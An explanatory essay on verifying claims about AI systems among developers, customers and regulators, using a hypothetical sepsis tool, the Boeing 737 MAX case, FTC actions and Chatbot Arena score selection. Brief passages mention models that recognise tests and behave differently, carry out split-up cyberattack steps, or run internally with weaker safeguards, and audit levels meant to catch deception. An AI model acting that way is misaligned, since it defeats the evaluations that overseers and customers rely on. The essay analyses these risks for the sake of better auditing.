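# Verifying AI systems when developers, customers and regulators want different things

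## The three parties, what each wants and what each can see

Verifying an AI system means finding out whether a specific claim about it is true. The claim may concern what the system can do, how often it errs, or how the company behind it guards against misuse. Most people who rely on such claims cannot check them alone. A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually cannot inspect its inner workings, and the regulator that decides whether hospitals can use it may never see it used on a ward.

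The idea of "verifiable claims" in AI goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report that Miles Brundage and others published in April 2020. They asked how far organisations that develop AI can and do make claims that other parties can assess, and they surveyed ways of demonstrating that a system is safe, secure, fair or protective of privacy. On their account, a developer earns trust by providing evidence for its claims. They describe verifiable claims as one part of trustworthy development and say that much also depends on whether relevant laws exist and are enforced.

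### The parties and the terms

The developer is the organisation that builds or trains an AI system and makes claims about it. The customer is the firm or public body that buys the system and uses it. The regulator is a public authority with legal power over developers, customers or both. An assessor, such as an evaluator or auditor, is a person or body outside these three parties that tests a system or checks a claim. An organisation can hold more than one role. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own patients' data is also partly a developer, and a government may buy systems that it also regulates.

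A claim is a statement about a system or a company's practices that can be true or false. Evaluation is measuring what a system does or can do. Verification is narrower, since it means finding out whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of whether claims are accurate or whether an organisation meets a standard. These definitions are close to those that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives for the most capable models, and they apply equally well to ordinary products.

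The worked numbers all come from one invented example. A developer offers a hospital a system that reads patients' records and warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The developer claims that the system catches 90% of cases, which would normally mean that it warns staff about 90 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis and misses 10. The hospital wants to know whether the figure will hold on its own wards, and the regulator wants to know whether to allow the product, and on what conditions.

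### Why use does not settle the question

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more about the product than the other. The sepsis developer knows which patients its test drew on, how many versions it tried and which results it left out, while the hospital knows only the number in the brochure. If the hospital cannot tell whether a claimed 90% came from careful testing, it has no reason to pay more for a carefully tested product, and the developer that spent money on testing is at a disadvantage. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in frontier AI wherever cautious and incautious companies can make similar claims.

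Buyers can judge some goods by inspecting them and others by using them for a while, but they cannot judge the quality of credence goods even after use. A driver whose car runs again after a repair, for example, still does not know whether the old part needed replacing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) classes AI capabilities as credence goods. It argues that consumers cannot assess these capabilities directly and so rely on benchmark scores, the published results of standard tests.

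This can happen at the hospital without any dishonesty. Suppose that 200 of its patients develop sepsis in a year and the system warns about 140 of them, a true catch rate of 70%. Staff examine the patients with warnings closely and record all 140 cases. Of the 60 patients without a warning, staff recognise 15; the other 45 recover or die under some other diagnosis. The hospital's records now contain 155 cases, and the system warned about 140 of them, which is 90%. The records therefore appear to confirm a false claim. To discover the error, someone would have to review the records of patients without warnings, which is slow work that nobody has an obvious reason to pay for.

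The credence label fits some qualities of a system better than others. The hospital will know within a week or so whether the software is slow or gives the nurses too many alarms. Dave and colleagues built a simulated market in which consumers' satisfaction depends on the capability they actually receive, so the simulated buyers do learn from use. The credence problem is worst for rare failures and for errors that leave no trace in the customer's records.

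### What each party stands to gain and lose

The table covers the moment when someone reports a favourable finding, for example that the 90% claim holds. Its entries are based on the hospital case, but most would also apply to hiring software or a general-purpose model.

| Party | Gains from a favourable finding | Loses if the finding is false | Can observe | Would rather not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
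| Developer | Sales, investment, entry to the market | Lawsuits, refunds and reputation, often long after the sale | Training data, internal tests, discarded versions, usage data from many customers | Trade secrets, poor results, known weaknesses |
| Customer | Grounds for buying, and cover if something later goes wrong | Patients' safety, legal liability, money already spent | Its own patients, staff and outcomes; published scores; whatever the developer hands over | Patient data, its own mistakes, how staff really use the system |
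| Regulator | A decision that it can defend, and a useful product on the market | Public harm under its own approval, and credibility | Submitted files, public reports, audits, incident reports, whatever its powers let it demand | Gaps in expertise, backlogs, past approvals that now look mistaken |

The timing of gains and losses matters as much as what they are. A developer gains immediately, but its losses come later, if at all. Patients suffer most from a false finding, though they have no part in the transaction.

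Of the three parties, the regulator has the least direct view. Dave and colleagues assume in their model that regulators cannot observe a developer's capabilities or consumers' satisfaction, and that they act on public signals, incident reports and press coverage. A regulator that can demand documents or inspect premises will see more, but it still needs staff who can interpret what they find. It has to hire them on a budget that politicians set, in competition with companies that can usually pay more. Those politicians may also want the industry to grow because it brings investment and jobs, and they will complain to a regulator that delays a popular product.

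A regulator can employ experts and still oversee a company poorly. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee concluded that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had too little insight into Boeing's activities to oversee them properly. The committee blamed "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to Axios, in *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing."

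### Who does the checking

A developer checking its own system has better access than anyone else. It can rerun a test, inspect the data and ask the engineers. It also has the most to gain from a good result. A customer such as a hospital can check how the system performs with its own patients and staff, which the developer cannot easily reproduce. But the customer generally sees only the system's outputs, and a hospital manager who championed the purchase may be reluctant to find fault with it.

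An outside assessor can be free of both interests, but it starts with the least information and depends on the developer for more. Often the developer also pays its fee, an arrangement known as auditee pays. An assessor with more access therefore tends to be less independent. For the sepsis system, the developer's test, the hospital's trial and an assessor's examination would each measure something somewhat different, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

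### When the customer sides with the developer

On many questions the customer and the regulator both want the truth from the developer, but the customer can also share the developer's interest in withholding it. Suppose the regulator considers requiring every nurse to take a two-day course before using the sepsis system. The hospital would have to pay for the course and find cover for the nurses, and the developer would have a harder product to sell. Both would then want the regulator to hear that the system is simple.

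The customer may also be regulated. The European Union's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer" and gives it duties. A hospital that is a deployer has a reason not to look too closely for faults in the system, since a fault may also put the hospital in breach.

Both things happened with the 737 MAX, in an industry with a long tradition of safety regulation. Boeing began developing the aircraft in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient successor to the 737 NG. The FAA had to decide whether the new model was airworthy and, through a separate group of staff, how much extra training NG pilots would need. The U.S. Department of Justice (2021) described what followed in a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true. Training levels ran from A to E. A pilot could finish Level B on a tablet in hours, while Level D generally meant a session in a full-flight simulator. Airlines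 would have to meet whatever requirement the FAA set, and if it required simulator training, they would have to buy simulators costing millions of dollars each and lose revenue while their pilots trained.

The House committee found that in December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. The committee estimated that Boeing could owe nearly $400 million, a sum that appears to include aircraft on which Southwest held only an option. Simulators were also scarce. In January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator and 4,200 pilots qualified on the 737. Boeing announced in July 2014 that NG pilots would need no simulator course to fly the MAX, two years before the FAA reached even a provisional decision.

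Two former managers of the programme told the committee that the aim was safety, because pilots might fly an NG and a MAX on the same day and would be less likely to get confused if the two handled alike. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the two aircraft behave alike or pilots know where they differ.

They differed in a piece of flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. In June 2015 Boeing staff told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn that passenger flights would not normally make. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including take-off and landing speeds. It told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness but not the training group, which needed the information and provisionally settled on Level B without it in August 2016.

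That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the statement of facts, the two men then kept the information from the training group, and the chief technical pilot asked the group to delete MCAS from its report. The FAA published the report in July 2017. It specified Level B training and, like the pilots' manuals, did not mention MCAS. MCAS activated on both of the flights that crashed, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019.

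The House committee found that some foreign carriers had wanted simulator training and that Boeing talked them out of it. In June 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot told one airline that there was "absolutely no reason" for it, and in a message to a colleague that month he complained that Lion Air might need a simulator. Boeing also knew for more than a year that a cockpit alert comparing two sensors did not work on most of the MAX fleet, and did not tell the airlines. Boeing and the FAA do not regard the alert as critical to safety. So the customers who stood to save on training lacked some of the facts they needed to judge whether the saving was safe.

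How far up the company the fault went is still disputed. The statement of facts attributes the deceit to two employees. Boeing's admission gives that account weight, but the admission was also a condition of avoiding a trial. A Texas jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of wire fraud in 2022. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, placed fault higher in the company, citing management's directive that there be no simulator training and an award that Boeing gave its technical pilots a month after the provisional decision.

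The 2021 agreement deferred Boeing's prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States, in return for about $2.5 billion and a promise to improve compliance. In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme (*United States v. Boeing Company*). Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. The two sides reached a new settlement in 2025 worth a further $1.1 billion, and the court dismissed the charge that November without a trial. The families' appeal failed in March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026), and the appeals court refused a rehearing in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

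## Weighing evidence from a party with a stake in the result

A favourable result from a developer is evidence, but weaker evidence than the same result from someone with nothing to gain. How much weaker depends on how likely the developer would have been to report a good result if its claim were false. If the developer would nearly always have reported good results even for a poor system, a customer learns almost nothing from a good result, even when every figure is accurate.

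### How far a pass should change anyone's mind

Suppose the hospital initially gives the sepsis claim a 50% chance of being true. Call a system good if it actually catches 90% of cases and bad if it catches far fewer. A good system passes a test 95% of the time, because an unlucky sample of patients will occasionally make it fail. A bad system passes 70% of the time if the developer chose the test, and 10% of the time if an outsider did. The hospital and these rates are hypothetical.

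In a hypothetical group of 200 systems, half are good and half are bad. On the developers' own tests, 95 good systems and 70 bad ones pass, so a hospital that knows only that its system passed can be 95/165, or about 58%, confident that the system is good. On outsiders' tests, 95 good systems and 10 bad ones pass, so the hospital can be 95/105, or about 90%, confident.

The same sum works from any starting point if one uses odds:

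odds after the result = odds before it × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. It is about 1.4 for a pass on the developer's test and 9.5 for a pass on the outsider's. A more sceptical hospital, which began at 20%, would move to only 25% after a pass on the developer's test but to 70% after a pass on the outsider's. The developer's system would have to pass seven or eight of the developer's own tests, each independent of the others, to match one pass on an outsider's test. The tests are hardly independent if the same team picks the same sort of patients every time.

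When a developer publishes results about its own product, readers should give a poor result much more weight than a good one. On the developers' tests, 5 good systems and 30 bad ones fail, so a fail should cut the hospital's confidence in a system from 50% to about 14%. Likewise, when the manager who championed the purchase reports a fault, the hospital board should give that much more weight than the same manager's praise.

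Nobody can look up the 70% for a real developer, but a hospital can estimate it roughly by asking what the developer was free to decide: which patients to include, what counted as a case of sepsis, how many times to run the test, and whether to publish. The fewer of these choices the developer had, the lower the figure. If the figure were 40%, for instance, a pass on the developer's test would raise the hospital's confidence to 70%.

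### Choosing a favourable test

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, traced the source of that number in its August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

Students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from tests on academic text. The students also published results for other kinds of text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado's users mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday prose. According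 to the FTC, the company had never tested the tool on that kind of writing.

The number was genuine, and it came from people who were giving the model away. Workado chose which of their numbers to print. The others were public, but to find them a customer would first have had to learn whose model it was.

The regulator also chose which figure to publicize. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said that testing had put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text at just 53%, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". According to the complaint, the tool caught 53.2% of AI-written text, but its accuracy across AI-written and human-written text was 74.5%. Either figure refutes the 98.3% claim, but anyone who read only the announcement would think the tool less accurate than the students had found it.

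Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC says its final order bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence". Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The announced terms included no fine, though a later breach could cost up to $53,088 per violation. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it is still unsettled what counts as competent and reliable evidence of an AI system's performance, but expects it to include information about training and testing.

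If false claims reliably led to penalties, customers could discount developers' claims less. Enforcement in the United States has continued. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC began more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025, and that many of the recent ones concern claims to other businesses, for which the agency demands the same evidence as for claims to consumers. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000. They had sold small businesses an AI service that supposedly listened to people's conversations through their devices. The FTC alleged that the service consisted of bought email lists (Mondaq, *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks Of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims*). A month later the US securities regulator sued a supposed trading platform that advertised AI signals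 with "a 98 percent accuracy rate". The regulator alleges that the platform did not exist (Legal 500, *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims*, 2026).

These last two cases are easy because the authorities say the products did not exist. A developer that claims 90% when the truth is 82% is much harder to catch. The nearest parallel to the sepsis system is a 2024 dispute between the Texas attorney general and Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records. Pieces advertised a rate of severe "hallucinations", or statements the AI had made up, of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and the two sides settled without a payment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations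 of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The settlement left hospitals without an agreed rate.

### Reporting the best of many runs

Even with a fair test, a developer can run it several times and publish only the best result, which is a form of selective reporting. Suppose the sepsis system truly catches 85% of cases, and the measured figure varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly what one would expect if each run used 140 new patients with sepsis. A single run is about as likely to come out too low as too high, but the best of ten runs will nearly always come out too high. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 4.6 points, above the true value. The developer can therefore expect to report about 89.6%.

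The inflation from choosing the best run grows slowly with the number of runs, from 1.7 points with two runs to 6.7 with fifty. The chance of reaching a target score grows faster. This system has about a 5% chance of scoring 90% or more in one run, and a 39% chance of doing so at least once in ten. Choosing among runs is therefore one way a bad system can pass most of its developer's tests.

If the developer had published the average of its ten runs, the typical error would have been about 1 point, less than for a single run. A customer has to know that there were ten runs to know to subtract 4.6 points from the published best score. This correction also assumes that the developer ran the same system every time. If it tried ten different versions, the best-scoring one may really be better than the others, and only a fresh test of that version will show how much of its lead was luck.

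Companies that make language models have had the chance to select results in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of about 2 million such contests, covering 243 models, and found that some companies tested several unreleased versions in private and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

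To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and so gave no evidence of a real difference. The paper's summary puts the simulated gain from ten private versions at about 100 points, while a later passage gives about 50 points for twenty. LMArena objected that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much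 the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in.

Both sides have a stake in the result. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site and competes with the companies the paper names. LMArena needs people to trust its rankings. The margins of error on the identical copies, about 21 points either way, allow a rough check of both sides' figures. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points from luck alone. That gain is twice LMArena's figure and less than half of the paper's lower one, and it would shrink with more votes.

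A company that picks its best score benefits from the variation within the margins, so LMArena does not answer the objection by pointing out, correctly, that identical models would have overlapping margins. Its point about new votes is stronger. Voting continues after a model's release, so the lucky part of its score should fade, though perhaps not before customers and journalists have read the launch ranking. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena agreed to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

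Private testing may give companies a second advantage, because they can collect visitors' questions and train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

New votes don't correct a ranking if the version being ranked differs from the one customers can use. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, behind only a Google model. It gave longer and more engaging answers than the version Meta released to the public, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When LMArena ranked the public version, it came 32nd, according to a user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI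 model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to start his own company, but his admission is easier to believe because it reflected badly on an organisation whose research he had helped to lead.

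### When the developer publishes nothing

According to a well-known argument in economics, customers should not have to worry about missing results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose that five developers sell sepsis systems with true catch rates of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Each knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know this. If all five stay silent, buyers will assume the average, 70%, so the developers at 90% and 80% will publish. Buyers will then expect only 60% from the rest, so the developer at 70% will publish too. That lowers the expected rate to 55%, and the developer at 60% will publish. Only the developer at 50% will stay silent, and buyers can infer its rate from that.

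Economists call this unravelling. It depends on assumptions that often fail for AI systems. If they held, regulators would not need to force developers to disclose anything, and a customer could treat a missing result as a bad one.

Not every developer knows how well its own system would score on a test. Where testing is optional, a developer that doubts its product can decline to test it and then say truthfully that it has no results. Not knowing may even be safer, since a developer that found a fault and sold the system anyway would be in a worse position in court.

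Cost can also keep a developer from testing a good system. If a proper trial costs $300,000 and would bring in only $200,000 of extra profit, a sensible developer will skip it however good the system is. Small companies with good products then have no trial results to show, and neither do large companies hiding bad products. A customer who assumes the worst of all of them will reject some good systems.

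Customers often cannot see whether a developer ran a test, so they cannot tell a developer that withheld a bad result from one that never ran the test. Suppose the developers of the 100 good and 100 bad systems in the earlier example publish only passes on the outsider's test. If every developer takes the test, 5 good systems and 90 bad ones have no published result, so a system without one has about a 5% chance of being good. If only half take it, and good and bad systems are equally likely to be tested, the group without published results also includes 50 good and 50 bad untested systems, and the chance rises to about 36%. If one developer in ten takes the test, the chance is 48%, and the lack of a published result is hardly evidence at all.

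A firm may also stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants (*Silence is Safest*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A sepsis system that gives many warnings will appeal to a ward worried about missed cases and put off one whose nurses already hear too many alarms. A developer that cannot tell which kind of ward it is dealing with may prefer not to publish figures for either missed cases or alarms.

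Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Customers could then see every test and again draw conclusions from a missing result. LMArena's policy has been to publish results only for models that the public can use. This spares companies some embarrassment over unfinished work, but it prevents outsiders from counting the attempts.

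### Keeping the test questions secret

A developer that does not know the questions in advance cannot tune its system to them, so it has less influence over the result. Dave and colleagues tested in their simulated market whether keeping questions secret also brings scores closer to what customers experience.

In a 40-month simulation, six AI companies divide their budgets each month among research, safety and product work. Language models make the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the investors, while fixed rules govern 51 groups of consumers. Thirteen benchmarks measure six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and coding, and each benchmark weights them differently. A company's published score on a benchmark is the best it has achieved so far, which builds selective reporting into the simulation. The main measure is the gap between that score and the satisfaction of the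 consumers whose needs most closely match the benchmark.

When Dave and colleagues replaced public questions with secret ones on all 13 benchmarks, the gap narrowed on 10. It widened in all ten runs on the other three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. When simple rules replaced the language models, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

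The gap can widen because the simulation assumes that secret questions measure a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Suppose a company's model scores 60 for medical knowledge and 80 for reasoning. A clinical benchmark that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% would score it at 67. If the secret questions weight knowledge at 45% and reasoning at 55%, the score rises to 71, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. Most companies in the simulation have models that are stronger at reasoning than at knowledge, because the benchmarks as a whole give more weight to reasoning and the companies invest accordingly. When Dave and colleagues kept the questions secret but left the mix unchanged, the consistent pattern disappeared.

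The finding therefore depends heavily on how Dave and colleagues built the simulation. They set by hand which way secrecy shifts each benchmark's weights and did not test whether any real benchmark shifts that way. They calculated satisfaction with a formula, and four of the 13 benchmarks change direction if it counts only the consumers who care most about safety. Starting with a different set of benchmarks stopped the clinical and legal gaps from widening in the rule-based runs. They offer the results as hypotheses and say that the simulation "predicts no real market". They are also unsure whether it applies where buyers run their own trials, as a hospital might.

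A system could plausibly do better on an assessor's secret test records than it would on an ordinary ward. Suppose an assessor tests the sepsis system on secret records from a specialist centre, where staff take blood samples every few hours. The developer cannot tune the system to those patients, but the system may do well simply because it has more data than an ordinary ward would provide. Outside researchers found that a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, performed much worse than the company had reported. To check whether a test result is likely to hold on its own wards, the hospital would need to know where the secret records came from and how closely those patients resemble its own, which the assessor can usually say without revealing the records. Secrecy also helps less when a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

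## Writing a claim that someone else can test

When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built", as the company explained in a November 2026 post on safety testing, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. An outsider cannot check the claim as worded, because it leaves out which tests the company used and how much the score improved. If an assessor ran another test and the new model did worse, the company could reply that it had meant different tests.

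A claim can include a number and still be too vague to test. Workado's 98.3% figure was precise, but it held only for academic text. The sepsis developer's claim, "our system catches 90% of cases", leaves just as much unspecified.

### Rewriting the sepsis claim

The developer could begin by naming the product and its settings, such as version 3.2 with the alarm set to sound at a risk score of 60 out of 100. If a hospital lowers the setting to 40, the same software will catch more cases and raise more false alarms.

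The developer should also state which patients the claim covers. If the system was tested on adults in general wards where nurses recorded pulse, temperature and blood pressure at least every four hours, the result may not hold for children, or on a ward where nurses take readings twice a day. General-purpose models have the same problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested.

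The word "catches" also needs a definition. A warning is of little use if staff are already treating the patient for sepsis, so only warnings that come before treatment should count. Doctors who cannot see the warnings should decide which patients had sepsis, and they should review the records of patients with and without warnings. Otherwise they will overlook the same missed cases that made a system that catches 70% of cases appear to catch 90% in the hospital's own records. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, doctors must read about 10,000 records to find 200 cases, which takes about 1,700 hours at ten minutes per record.

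A system that warned staff about every patient would catch 100% of cases, so the claim needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose the limit is 10% of patients without sepsis. Among 10,000 patients, the system could give 180 correct warnings and 980 false ones, so fewer than one warning in six would be correct. A hospital might reasonably refuse to buy such a system even if the 90% figure were true.

The parties must also agree in advance what result would refute the claim. Suppose they choose 172 or fewer catches in 200 cases. A system that truly catches 90% would fail by bad luck about 4% of the time, and one that catches 80% would fail about 99% of the time. A smaller test is much less informative. If the refuting result were 40 or fewer catches in 50 cases, the 80% system would pass 44% of the time.

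The cut-off also determines whether errors are more likely to favor the developer or the regulator. A system that truly catches 85% has about a 32% chance of passing the 200-case test. A regulator could reduce that chance to about 4% by requiring at least 179 catches, but a system that truly catches 90% would then fail about 35% of the time. Only a larger test would reduce both errors.

Finally, the claim needs an end date and a list of changes that would end it sooner. Brundage and colleagues want every certification of a frontier system to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to define which changes require a new evaluation. They acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on how large a change in a model's abilities should be to trigger one. The rewritten claim might read:

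> This claim covers version 3.2, with its alarm set at 60, on general wards where nurses record vital signs at least every four hours. The system warns staff before treatment begins for at least 90% of adults who develop sepsis. It warns staff about no more than 10% of other adults. Doctors who cannot see the warnings will decide who had sepsis. We will withdraw this claim if the system catches 172 or fewer of 200 consecutive sepsis cases. The claim lapses after one year, or earlier if we change the model or the hospital changes the alarm setting or its records software.

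Whoever publishes the result should also describe how the assessor reached it. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, offers a checklist: who the assessor was, what the evaluation covered, what methods the assessor used, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

### What each party would leave loose

The developer has most reason to leave the version and the patients vague. It updates its software often and would like last year's result to cover this year's product, and it can sell to more wards with a claim about "patients" than with one about adults on general wards. But a developer can also gain from a claim that is too narrow. If the system works best at one specialist centre, a precise claim about that centre will be true but almost useless to other hospitals.

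The hospital would rather leave its own duties out of the claim, because if the claim depends on readings every four hours and the nurses fall behind, the developer can blame the hospital for missed cases. The hospital may also want to raise the alarm setting when nurses complain about false alarms, and still hold the developer to its promise of 90%.

A regulator may prefer the phrase "adequate performance" to a number. If it sets the threshold at 90% and a widely used system scores 89%, it must either act against a product that hospitals rely on or explain why it hasn't. Each end date also requires a review, which the regulator must find staff to carry out. A better reason for some looseness is that developers may tune their products to a fixed number at the expense of qualities that nobody measures.

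### Claims that tests can refute but not prove

The sepsis claim concerns a rate among a defined group of patients, so a large enough sample can support it. Developers of frontier models often need to make a different kind of claim, for example that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but cannot establish an upper limit. If the model fails a task, another tester with better instructions or tools may still get it to succeed.

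A developer can instead make a claim about the search for evidence. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an assessor who reports that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Someone else can check that statement, but readers still have to judge whether three weeks was enough.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to state and defend the assumptions that connect such a search to a conclusion about safety. Developers would have to show, for example, that they had considered all the relevant threats, that the test tasks represented the real ones well, and that the testers had elicited the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well, and they want regulation based on evaluations to halt development when the justification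 is inadequate. Applied strictly, this rule would probably stop much frontier development now. A regulator unwilling to go that far would have to accept some poorly supported assumptions, but would at least know which ones.

### How hard the assessor looked

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier company deserves. Each level includes the access provided at the levels below it. Black-box access means seeing only a model's outputs, grey-box access includes some of its internals, and white-box access includes all of them. The readiness dates are estimates from early 2026.

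| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness | Error or deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box, plus the model's written reasoning and some internal documents | The auditor's own tests, limited attempts to break safeguards, key interviews | Achievable now | Obvious errors only |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Repeating some company tests, comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 | Errors, carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
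| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, and any system, process or decision | Automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Perhaps early 2027, with prompt investment | Most deception, unless someone compromises the monitoring or several parties collude |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, training data, physical sites | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware tests | Perhaps late 2027, with prompt investment | Deliberate deception, except by unforeseen methods or through compromised hardware |

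The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for selective reporting. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. If the sepsis developer had run its test ten times and published only the best score, that auditor would probably never learn about the other nine runs. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the tests and samples the logs, and so would have a fair chance of finding them.

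Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count a review by the evaluation organisation METR of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they could benefit if companies bought more audits. The paper is more credible because it lists what each level would miss. Brundage and colleagues say in the summary that auditors at the highest level can rule out significant deception, but they acknowledge in the detailed description that no system of verification gives an absolute guarantee.

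### When a correct finding misleads

An assessor can be right about one part of a company and still give readers the wrong idea of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

A company may have dozens of models and versions, only a few of them public. Suppose its engineers use an internal model that has fewer safeguards than the public chatbot and can change the company's own code. If an assessor finds that the chatbot is well controlled, anyone who treats that finding as a verdict on the whole company will miss the greater danger. The paper calls this mistake portfolio blindness.

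A finding can mislead readers if the system's configuration changes after the test, even when the model stays the same. An assessor might test a model with a strict filter on its answers, and the company might later relax the filter or connect the model to a web browser. The finding is still true of the system the assessor tested, but customers are now using a different one, perhaps without knowing it.

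A system built from safe parts can also be unsafe, which the paper calls non-compositional safety. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but carry out each step when another program presents the steps as separate, innocent-looking tasks. Conversely, good controls can make a worrying model fairly safe. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about usefulness in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, citing a METR trial in which programmers expected AI tools to save them time but took longer when they used them. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is poor evidence about current ones, but it shows why a test of the tool alone may not predict what people achieve with it.

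The last error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company might guard its public service carefully but store the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

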